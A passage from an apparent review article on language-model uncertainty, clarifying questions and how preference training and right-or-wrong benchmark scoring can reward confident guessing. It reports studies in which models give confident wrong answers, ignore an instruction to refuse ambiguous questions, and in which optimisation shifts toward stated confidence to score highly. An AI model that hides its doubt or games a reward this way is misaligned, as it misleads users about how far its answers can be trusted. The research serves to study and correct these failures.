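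A model can only report uncertainty if its computation differs in some way between questions it can answer and questions it can't. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues provided early evidence of such a difference. They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Larger models did fairly well at both, although the predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

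Ferrando and colleagues later looked for the signal inside the network in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that respond to films, cities, songs and athletes the model has facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar names. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features made the model decline questions about famous entities, and turning up the others made it invent details about unknown ones, so the features influence the answer.

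Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model can therefore name Michael Jordan's sport and decline to answer about an invented person. The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

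This is good evidence of an internal signal for knowledge uncertainty, but it reveals little about intent uncertainty. Both kinds of football are familiar to the model, so a familiarity signal does not indicate that the word has two meanings.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested intent uncertainty more directly with a puzzle. A human helper sees a target pattern of four blocks, and an AI worker sees 24 similar-looking pieces. The helper describes a piece for the worker to pick. If the helper says "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the request is ambiguous for the worker, but the helper can't see this.

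GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements. The probability it gave to the piece number as it wrote its answer averaged 97%, which is badly overconfident. When asked in a separate call to spread its belief over all 24 pieces, however, it gave the piece it had chosen 55% on average.

Asking GPT-4.1 to state its beliefs fixed its average confidence. The stated beliefs were much better calibrated than the token probabilities, but hardly better at separating correct placements from incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect placement were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated belief about 65% of the time and the higher token probability 64% of the time, where chance is 50%.

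Poelitz and colleagues then replayed recorded turns with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and varied how vague the instructions were. The clearest version gave the number, colour, pattern and position of the piece, and the vaguest said only "Place the next piece." As the instructions became vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated beliefs rose from about 1.9 bits to 4.0 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely pieces. The stated beliefs therefore reflected the vagueness. But the measure is crude, because even the clearest instructions, which gave the piece's number, produced an entropy equivalent to three or four equally likely pieces.

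By contrast, adding look-alike pieces to the board without changing the instruction raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed entropy. When boards were shown as images, the model's top choice changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes were to a look-alike. The model was about as confident in the new choice as in the old one. It settled on one of several similar pieces instead of dividing probability among them.

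Many real ambiguous requests probably resemble the look-alike boards more than the vague instructions. For example, the question about when the Harry Potter film came out is worded specifically, so a model that reacts mainly to vague wording would miss the ambiguity.

Published detection methods may also look better than they are. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should count only confident errors as hallucinations and keep "I don't know" answers separate. Of the 24 researchers with papers on hallucination who answered their survey, 23 agreed with this distinction, but only four said they had made it in their own work.

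Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by asking the same question again in different words, with different instructions and with different sampling settings. There are three outcomes:

- If any version gets the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.
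- If every version gets a wrong answer and none expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation".
- If no version gets the right answer but at least one expresses doubt, the question counts as expressed uncertainty.

In a re-evaluation on two models, 14 detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty, where the model could be brought to state its doubt, more often than either kind of hallucination. For confabulations, signals from inside the network were more informative than anything in the output.

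The test also complicates the idea of a knowledge boundary, because a semantic illusion falls on one side or the other depending on how the question is phrased. The labels take about ten paraphrases to stabilize. A single doubtful reply among the paraphrases is enough for a question to be labeled "expressed uncertainty", so the label includes some questions for which a user who asked only once would have received a wrong answer stated with full confidence.

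### Mistaking the source of uncertainty

A model that detects a problem must still work out whether it lies in the request or in the model's own knowledge before it can decide whether to ask, search or abstain. Ren and colleagues tested 18 models on this using UA-Bench, a benchmark they built from more than 3,500 questions in six datasets.

Some UA-Bench questions have an answer but are hard without tools, such as problems from mathematical olympiads or questions that require combining several obscure facts. The others have no single answer, often because the researchers removed a necessary number. A model can give an answer, report that the question itself is flawed ("data uncertainty"), or report that the question is fine but beyond its ability ("model uncertainty"). The prompt tells the model to answer only when very confident, so UA-Bench measures what models do when invited to admit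 uncertainty rather than what they do by default.

The benchmark has no fixed list of questions that are too hard. An answerable question counts as a case of model uncertainty for a given model if that model fails to answer it correctly. Each of the two labels then gets an F1 score, which combines how many of the right cases receive the label with how many of the wrong ones do. Ren and colleagues adjust for the different sizes of the two groups, and their formula simplifies to

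$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

where $r$ is the share of questions that deserve the label and get it, and $f$ is the share of questions in the other group that get it wrongly. A perfect model has $r = 1$ and $f = 0$, for a score of 100%.

On the knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for data uncertainty and 29.0 for model uncertainty. The scores and the formula behind them imply that it classed a question as beyond its ability in only 17% to 24% of the cases where it failed. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or classed the question itself as faulty.

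The 72.0 is only 5.3 points above the 66.7 that a model would score by blaming the question every time it failed to give a correct answer ($r = 1$ and $f = 1$). The best of the 18 models on this measure, GPT-4o, scored 78.2. Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at spotting flawed questions and bad at admitting their own limits. The first claim is shaky, because a score around 70 can come from real skill or from a habit of blaming the question, and only the score for the other label helps to tell them apart.

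Gemini 3 Flash's gap reversed on the reasoning questions, with scores of 57.6 for data uncertainty and 70.7 for model uncertainty, so the gap is not a fixed trait of the model.

Ren and colleagues describe how models can treat a question with missing information as too hard, or a clear question as vague. One problem compares how fast Marissa and Ruiz make chocolates but never gives either person's rate. Models introduced symbols for the unknown quantities, got stuck, and reported that the problem was beyond their ability. Another question asks which joke was removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question is obscure but clear, and models that lacked the fact called it vague. A user who got that reply might waste several messages rephrasing a question that was already clear.

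In the paper, Qwen3-235B's model uncertainty score on the reasoning questions was 84.8 for the ordinary version and 0.0 for the "thinking" version, which writes out long reasoning before answering. The two versions are separately trained releases, not one model with thinking turned on and off. The table gives the model uncertainty scores for all five sizes of Qwen3.

| Model | Knowledge questions, ordinary → thinking | Reasoning questions, ordinary → thinking |
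|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.7 → 19.3 | 36.6 → 12.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 → 19.0 | 23.3 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 → 35.6 | 24.5 → 18.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.2 → 65.0 | 52.2 → 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.2 → 40.5 | 84.8 → 0.0 |

Thinking lowered the score on reasoning questions at every size, but raised it on knowledge questions in three of five cases. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning leads a model to treat questions as solvable, so when it can't find a solution, it attributes the failure to the question. This fits the right-hand column, and other tests of abstention have also found problems with reasoning models. But long reasoning doesn't necessarily have this effect, since GPT-5 mini, which they also group with the thinking models, had the highest model uncertainty score on reasoning questions, at 89.5.

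Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 72.3% in the ordinary version to 35.5% in the thinking version, which is odd for a model built to reason. The thinking version may often have run out of space before reaching a final answer. The scoring program appears to count unfinished replies as wrong, and a model that never finishes its reply can't indicate that a problem is beyond its ability.

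Data uncertainty also differs from unclear intent, which a clarifying question could resolve. Many of the unanswerable knowledge questions, such as "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?", have no answer that anyone could supply. It is useful for a model to label such a question correctly, but asking the user what they meant wouldn't help. The maths problems with a missing number are closer to an ambiguous request, because the user may well have the number.

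Ren and colleagues tried to train the distinction into two small models. They rewrote maths problems with GPT-5 mini, removing information from some and making others extremely hard, and mixed them with ordinary problems. The 5,000 training examples comprised 2,852 ordinary problems, 1,594 very hard ones and 554 with missing information. The reward was:

- +1 for a correct answer or the correct uncertainty label
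- 0 for reporting a limit on an ordinary problem
- −1 for anything else

After training, the model uncertainty score of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode rose from 18.7 to 60.8 on reasoning questions and from 35.6 to 54.1 on knowledge questions, while its accuracy stayed about the same. The ordinary Qwen3-4B's score rose from 23.3 to 53.5 on reasoning questions and from 7.6 to 20.7 on knowledge questions. A second copy of Qwen3-4B, trained only on problems with answers, got worse at both labels on reasoning questions, and its data uncertainty score fell from 68.6 to 21.4.

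The gains on knowledge questions are more convincing than those on maths, because the training contained only maths. On maths, a model could earn the reward by recognising the style of the rewritten problems, which tend to involve huge ranges or many decimal places, without learning anything about its own limits. Ren and colleagues also leave out questions that are both unclear and too hard, where a model may not know enough to notice that something is missing.

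### Detecting uncertainty without mentioning it

Su and Cardie argue that models often recognise an ambiguous question and answer it anyway, a pattern they call "knowing but not showing". They tested ten older models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 labelled ambiguous in the dataset and 425 labelled clear. Each model answered the questions in one run and judged whether each question was ambiguous in another.

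Most models labeled 55% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. When asked to answer, none of the ten models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of these cases, and outright refusals were even rarer.

A model that calls ambiguous questions ambiguous gives evidence of knowledge only if it doesn't say the same of clear ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two groups, corrects for this. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The table shows results without retrieved passages, and the balanced accuracy values are calculated from Su and Cardie's figures.

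| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 61.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 59.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 59.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
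| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 55.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 54.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 53.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 52.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 50.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The average is 56.2%, so "knowing" is much too strong a word. GPT-4o has the highest score on ambiguous questions, but it also called 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. It found ambiguity in 65% of the questions that AmbigQA's workers had rewritten to have only one reading. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, most users who had asked clear questions would have been asked to clarify them needlessly. Answering directly may be a better policy when the model is this poor at detecting ambiguity.

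Some of the apparent errors may come from the dataset, because AmbigQA's workers often disagreed about what is ambiguous. The judging prompt also encourages models to call questions ambiguous, because it counts any question that "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts". A cleaner test might show that models are better at recognizing ambiguity. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, which suggests that many of the few clarifying questions models did ask had little to do with ambiguity.

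Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages related to each question. Balanced accuracy rose for nine of the ten models, bringing the average to 60.3%, though Su and Cardie conclude that the passages did little for the judgements. The models also asked even fewer clarifying questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's balanced accuracy rose to 67.2%, but the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. This is the study's best evidence of a gap between what a model can detect and what it does.

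The prompt may have widened the gap. Su and Cardie write that they asked the models to answer "directly", which gives a model good reason not to ask for clarification. They print the prompts for judging ambiguity but not the one for answering, so it's hard to tell how strongly that prompt discouraged questions.

One result in the appendix suggests that the instruction was not the only cause. In a run with a setting named "refuse if ambiguous", GPT-4o answered 53.6% of ambiguous questions correctly, almost the same as before. If it had refused the 80% that it judged ambiguous in the other task, it could have got at most about 20% right. It seems to have kept answering even when instructed to refuse, though the paper doesn't describe the setting any further.

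The figures for how often models ask clarifying questions are rough. A small model, GPT-5 nano, classified each reply by whether it contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, and its labels are inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, it labelled 99.5% of replies as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% should therefore have counted as "only answered", but the reported figure is 91.7%. That gap of more than seven points is larger than any of the asking rates in the table. We can still conclude that these models rarely asked, but not that one asked twice as often as another.

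The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues covers newer models and a task where asking for clarification is natural. The next table shows how often each model asked for it when the helper told it to place a piece.

| Model | Board shown as an image | Board described in text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

GPT-5 asked for clarification much more often than GPT-4.1, and nearly all of its questions named the pieces it was unsure about. With image boards, it also asked at better moments, on 22% of the turns where the AI worker in the original recording had placed the wrong piece and 11% of those where that worker had been right. With text boards, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

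GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but asked less than half as often. This may be partly because it made fewer mistakes. But it still got about a third of its placements wrong with image boards, so it had plenty of occasions to ask.

Vague instructions were an exception. With each step towards vagueness, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became more than 20 percentage points less likely to place any piece, compared with about 9 points for GPT-4.1. The newer models hold back when the wording is obviously incomplete, but look-alike pieces had almost no such effect, as one would expect if the models hadn't detected the ambiguity.

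All three models were more likely to leave a piece unplaced when their stated beliefs had higher entropy. So the models acted on their uncertainty to some extent, but entropy was a poor predictor of errors. A rule that expressed doubt whenever entropy was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong placements, but it would also have cast doubt on 41% to 48% of the correct ones. Making a model more willing to express doubt would therefore give users many false alarms along with the useful warnings.

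### What unspoken uncertainty does to the user

Poelitz and colleagues also tested how much the missing signals matter to people. They showed 210 participants recorded turns from the puzzle and asked them to take the helper's role and decide whether to accept the AI worker's moves, only 36.4% of which were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions. The last column below combines the acceptance rates with that 36.4% to give the number of right decisions (accepting a correct move or not accepting a wrong one) per 100 moves.

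| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's original message | 78% | 79% | 43 |
| The message and an exact description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% | 56 |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 67 |
| The same, with doubt expressed when the model's entropy was high | 50% | 60% | 54 |
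| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% | 68 |

When people had only the original message, they accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. The worker's messages were often vague or repeated the helper's own words, so they could not reveal a misunderstanding.

Expressing doubt helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the right answers, chose where to put it, but not when its placement was based on the model's own entropy. Of the moves that the entropy rule marked as doubtful, 69% were wrong, but about 64% of all moves were wrong, so the rule did little better than marking moves at random. With the entropy-based markings, participants accepted slightly fewer wrong moves and considerably fewer correct ones than with the description alone, though the differences in how well they told the two apart were not statistically significant. Participants judged recordings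 and could not ask questions, so a live conversation might have gone better.

The most practical of these results is that a plain description of the piece helped people catch many more wrong moves without making them worse at judging correct ones. This didn't require the model to detect any uncertainty. The worker only had to say exactly which piece it had placed, and the helper, who knew which piece they had meant, could see the mistake. Including the words "in the NFL" in an answer to the football question can reveal a misreading in the same way, even if the other meaning of "football" played no part in producing the answer.

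## How preference training can favour a guess over a question

Zhang and colleagues are not alone in suspecting that single-turn preferences favour direct answers. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, a study mostly from Microsoft Research, made the same conjecture. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters judge only the assistant's next message.
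2. A complete answer looks better to them than a question.
3. A reward model trained on their judgements learns the same taste.
4. Optimising a language model against that reward model strengthens the taste.

If all four hold, a model could detect that a request is ambiguous and still answer it, because training rewarded answers.

Herlihy and colleagues compare what preference training maximises with what the user cares about. Let $\theta$ be what the user wants, $q$ the request and $a$ the reply. Standard preference training maximises the expected value of $U(\theta, q, a)$, the usefulness of a single reply as annotators see it. The user cares about the usefulness of the whole conversation, $U(\theta, q, a_1, o_1, a_2, \dots)$, where $o_1$ is the user's response to the first reply and $a_2$ is the assistant's next reply. A clarifying question may make the conversation much more useful, but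 it adds almost nothing to the usefulness of the single reply.

They illustrated this with simulated users who wanted film recommendations that met up to four conditions. Replies that asked a question had no value in the first turn, since they recommended nothing. But they led to much better recommendations in the second turn, especially when the original request had mentioned at most one condition.

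### Ten users and one request

Suppose ten people ask who the highest paid football player is. Six mean soccer and four mean American football. The model can name a soccer player or ask which sport they mean.

Under single-turn preferences, each person compares the two messages as they stand. The six soccer fans see the answer they wanted and choose it. The other four see an answer about the wrong sport and presumably choose the question, so the guess wins 6–4. It could win by more if the raters didn't write the request themselves, because a rater who takes "football" to mean soccer can't tell that four users would be unhappy.

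Under double-turn preferences, the users answer the clarifying question and see the model's next answer. If that answer is always right, asking serves all ten users, while guessing serves six. The table shows what happens as the next answer gets less accurate, assuming the guess is always right for the six.

| Accuracy of the answer after the question | Users served by asking | Users served by guessing | Preferred reply |
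|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 | Question |
| 80% | 8 | 6 | Question |
| 70% | 7 | 6 | Question |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | Guess, if ties go to the answer |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | Guess |

The lower rows need explaining, because a model that knows the soccer answer before asking should still know it afterwards. Suppose it gets the soccer answer right with probability $m$ and the American football answer right with probability $n$. Guessing serves $6m$ users and asking serves $6m + 4n$, so asking does better if the model has any chance of getting the American football answer right, and the two tie if it has none. Guessing does better only when the exchange itself makes the model's answers worse, for example because the question misses the ambiguity or the model misreads the reply.

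The outcome also depends on whether ties are broken for each user or only after averaging. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing the reply that most annotators prefer, but their formula averages accuracy over all users and compares the averages. In the 100% row, the question scores 1.0 and the guess 0.6. If each user voted instead, with individual ties going to the guess, the six soccer fans would vote for the guess because they get the right answer either way. The guess would again win 6–4, even though everyone had seen the whole conversation.

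### Whether raters prefer an answer

Raters usually judge only the next message. PRISM and Community Alignment, two recent preference datasets, are partial exceptions because the annotators started the conversations themselves and so knew what they meant. This helps with ambiguity, but a rater comparing candidate replies still can't see the answer that a clarifying question would have led to.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of what raters prefer. They looked for recurring differences between the two replies in each comparison, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how much it changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions were preferred 7 percentage points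 more often, and replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected were preferred 14 points less often.

These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the result applies more to requests for advice than to factual questions such as those about football salaries. The preference also varies between datasets. Definitive, unqualified answers did better by 8 points on Reddit, but in Community Alignment, saying that the answer depended on the person's circumstances made no significant difference. The 7-point advantage is also modest, roughly 53.5% against 46.5%.

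Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had earlier searched four preference datasets for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure" to see how raters treat expressions of confidence. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), and raters preferred plain statements to both.

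However, a plain statement already sounds certain to readers. In another of the paper's experiments, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answer, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and looked up about 90% of the answers that began with doubt. A model that stops saying "I'm not sure" can therefore come across as overconfident even if it never says "I'm certain".

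Another 25 people played 50 rounds with feedback. During the first 20 rounds, the system gave five wrong answers with emphatic certainty. These people decided correctly 76% of the time in the rounds with misplaced confidence, and only 86% of the time in the later rounds, when the system was well calibrated. People whose system had instead been needlessly doubtful early on recovered to 98%. Preferring confident answers can therefore lead people to make worse decisions.

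Raters may mark down doubtful answers because those answers tend to be worse, rather than because raters dislike doubt itself. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to answer multiple-choice questions and express their confidence, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. Sadi and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models, where 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others. Researchers can't separate the two explanations using raters' choices alone, but they can with reward models, by adding a hedge to an answer and changing nothing else.

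### What reward models reward

Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, using questions about capitals and 30 common phrasings. On average, the model gave plain statements a score of 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of doubt −1.86. Leng and colleagues (2025) then attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to candidate replies and found that reward models commonly favoured high stated confidence, whether or not it was justified.

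Both results may have been limited to older reward models, so Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated the test on the OpenAssistant model and four newer ones near the top of a standard leaderboard, including the leader. They took answers to knowledge and reasoning questions and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some of them. A good reward model should rank plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers.

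All five models reversed the last two places in that order, scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Only the hedge had changed, so the quality of the answers can't explain this. The bias against hedging has also outlasted a well-known bias towards long answers. The OpenAssistant model favours long answers, but several of the newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, now penalise length. Nobody seems to have put the same effort into removing the bias against hedging.

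*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judgements and found that the models favoured vague statements and jargon considerably more than people did. Vague answers commit to very little, so it is too simple to say that confident answers win. These reward models may penalise explicit admissions of doubt rather than a lack of commitment.

There is less evidence on clarifying questions. Fein and colleagues tested hedged answers, which still contain an answer. A reward model that gives lower scores to "I'm not entirely sure" probably wouldn't give a high score to a reply with no answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

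### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Given the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, with strength $\beta$, the best possible outcome of preference training has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a|q) \propto \pi_{ref}(a|q)\, e^{r(q,a)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the starting model's probability for a reply and $r$ is the reply's reward. The odds of answering rather than asking therefore grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward for answering minus the reward for asking.

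A slight preference for answers in the ratings can in principle almost eliminate questions. Suppose raters choose the answer over the question 53.5% of the time, as in the HH-RLHF result. A reward model that reproduces this rate exactly scores the answer $\ln(0.535/0.465) \approx 0.14$ higher than the question. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of answering go up by a factor of about 4, so a model that used to ask half the time now asks 20% of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, the factor is about 1,100 and the model almost never asks.

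Actual models match this account only partly. Zhou and colleagues compared three models in the GPT-3 family: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and a version with preference training. When prompted to express their confidence, the first two used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the version with preference training used more phrases of certainty. Llama 2's chat models differed from its pretrained ones in the same way, but they had been through both kinds of training, so that comparison doesn't show which kind caused the difference.

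Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps against one of the five reward models that penalise hedging, with $\beta = 0.02$. By the formula, the model should have become much more confident, but its stated confidence did not change. It rose only when the researchers also penalised long replies, and the replies then became shorter and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions.

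Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the optimiser switching from length to confidence as a way to score highly once length was blocked. The result weakens the premise that optimisation strengthens any preference the reward model has, since here it did not strengthen the preference for confidence until length was blocked. But the starting model had already been through post-training, including instruction tuning. It may have hedged so rarely that there was little hedging left to remove, because training can only discourage replies that the model sometimes gives.

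### Training on the outcome of the question

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the suspected cause by judging a clarifying question on the answer it leads to. They first fine-tuned three small pretrained models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, on about 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Each model then wrote six candidate questions for each request in a much larger set. The researchers ranked the six and trained the models on the rankings with DPO.

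They ranked the questions in two main ways. In the single-turn version, an existing reward model, Starling, scored each question by itself. In the double-turn version, simulated users replied to each question, and the model then answered them. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. There was one simulated user for each answer that human annotators had accepted.

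The test set had 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 answers each. GPT-4 simulated the users. The F1 scores below compare each system's answers with the expected ones.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, plus single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
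| Always asks, plus double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat Starling, the single-turn reward model, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. This shows that a reward model given only the clarifying question is bad at telling useful questions from useless ones. The comparison doesn't test whether single-turn ratings discourage questions, because both systems always ask, and Starling only ranked questions against each other, never against answers. Starling had also learned from rankings by another AI model, so human raters don't necessarily share its failings.

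The two methods differ in how they score responses as well as in the number of turns. The double-turn score checks the final answer against a list of accepted answers, as the test does. Starling is a general-purpose judge of chatbot replies and wasn't trained for that test. A third ranking method in the paper also used the later turn, but scored questions by how probable they made the expected answers. With Llama 3 it did nearly as well as the main method (35.9), but with Llama 2 it did slightly worse than Starling (27.2 against 28.3). So using the later turn doesn't guarantee an improvement, and how the outcome is scored also matters.

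The gains on clear questions are also suspicious. Llama 3 scored 12.5 points higher on ambiguous questions with double-turn training than with direct answering, but it also scored 11.7 points higher on questions with only one accepted answer, which should have needed no clarification. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. But the gains may instead have come from the simulated user, which had access to the answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still include hints that a real user, who doesn't know the answer, couldn't have given.

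The last row of the table shows the setting closest to what an assistant needs, where the model could either answer or ask. Training compared a direct answer with the six clarifying questions, with ties going to the answer. Llama 2 asked about 56% of the time. Its decisions matched the human labels of which questions are ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. For Llama 3, the figures were 54.0% and 51.1%. A model that always asked would have scored 59.8%, because most of the test questions are ambiguous.

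The training, however, rewarded asking when it led to more right answers, not when it agreed with those labels. A small model that knows only one reading of a question gains nothing by asking about the others. Llama 2 scored 61.9%, against 55.4% for random choice, on a measure closer to the training's aim, which credits the model for answering directly when the question was clear and its answer was right. Trained models can also decide much better than chance. A system in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) learned to ask in every ambiguous case and no clear one, though on a much narrower task.

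### Whether double-turn raters would be better judges

A program checked each final answer in Zhang and colleagues' study, so their simulated users could not be fooled, but human raters might be. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of the people, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before answering. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the lock had to be in place within one week.

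People who had been asked questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt better understood. But they spent less time reading the answers, 55 seconds on average instead of 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the error was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

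Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers in the question group followed the preferences people had just stated. People in that group also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%). Even so, developers who replaced single-turn ratings with human double-turn ratings might remove the bias against questions but introduce a bias towards any answer that follows one.

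### Other possible causes

Preference training isn't the only stage that could produce the habit of guessing. A model fine-tuned on examples that never ask a question is unlikely to ask one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models fine-tuned only on clarifying questions always asked, before any preference training. After fine-tuning on a mixture of questions and direct answers, again without preference training, Llama 2 asked 12% of the time, Llama 3 40% and Gemma 43%. The mixture was built in the same way for all three, so the differences must come largely from the pretrained models.

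Pretraining text may also be a cause, though the evidence is mixed. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) found in *Grounding or Guesswork?* that language models check for mutual understanding far less often than people do. Web pages and books contain few exchanges in which a writer asks the reader a question and gets a reply, so models may have had few examples to learn from. But pretraining doesn't seem to explain why models express so little doubt, since the pretrained models that Zhou and colleagues tested expressed doubt more often than the finished ones. The evidence that preference training is responsible is therefore stronger for unhedged answers than for the failure to ask questions.

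Instructions also strongly affect whether a model asks. Herlihy and colleagues gave GPT-4 requests that lacked important details. With the default system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it mostly answered directly. When told to ask about important factors the user hadn't specified, and otherwise to answer, it switched to asking, often with more than three questions at once when the request was very vague. A milder instruction to consider whether it had enough information changed almost nothing.

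Other models ask with even less prompting. Baan and colleagues found that whether a model asked, answered or abstained varied a lot with the model and the prompt. Larger models often answered directly whatever the prompt, while the small OLMo2-7B asked a lot. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), a model prompted to choose among these options on AmbigQA asked too often. If a sentence or two of instructions can get a model to ask instead of guess, then training has set a default without removing the ability to ask.

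Developers may also want that default, because some benchmarks give no credit for asking a question and users may expect an immediate answer. Some products already ask questions when a wrong guess would waste a lot of work. Zheng and colleagues cite the documentation for OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents as examples of assistants that ask the user questions. A user can correct a bad guess about football with one more message, but deep research can spend many minutes on a report, and all of that work is wasted if the report covers the wrong sport.

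## How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a clarifying question earns no more than a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps factual hallucinations persist. In their account, pretraining leaves a model with a tendency to state falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true, and the scoring then gives developers little reason to remove that tendency. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on four frontier models.

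### Why pretraining produces false statements

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

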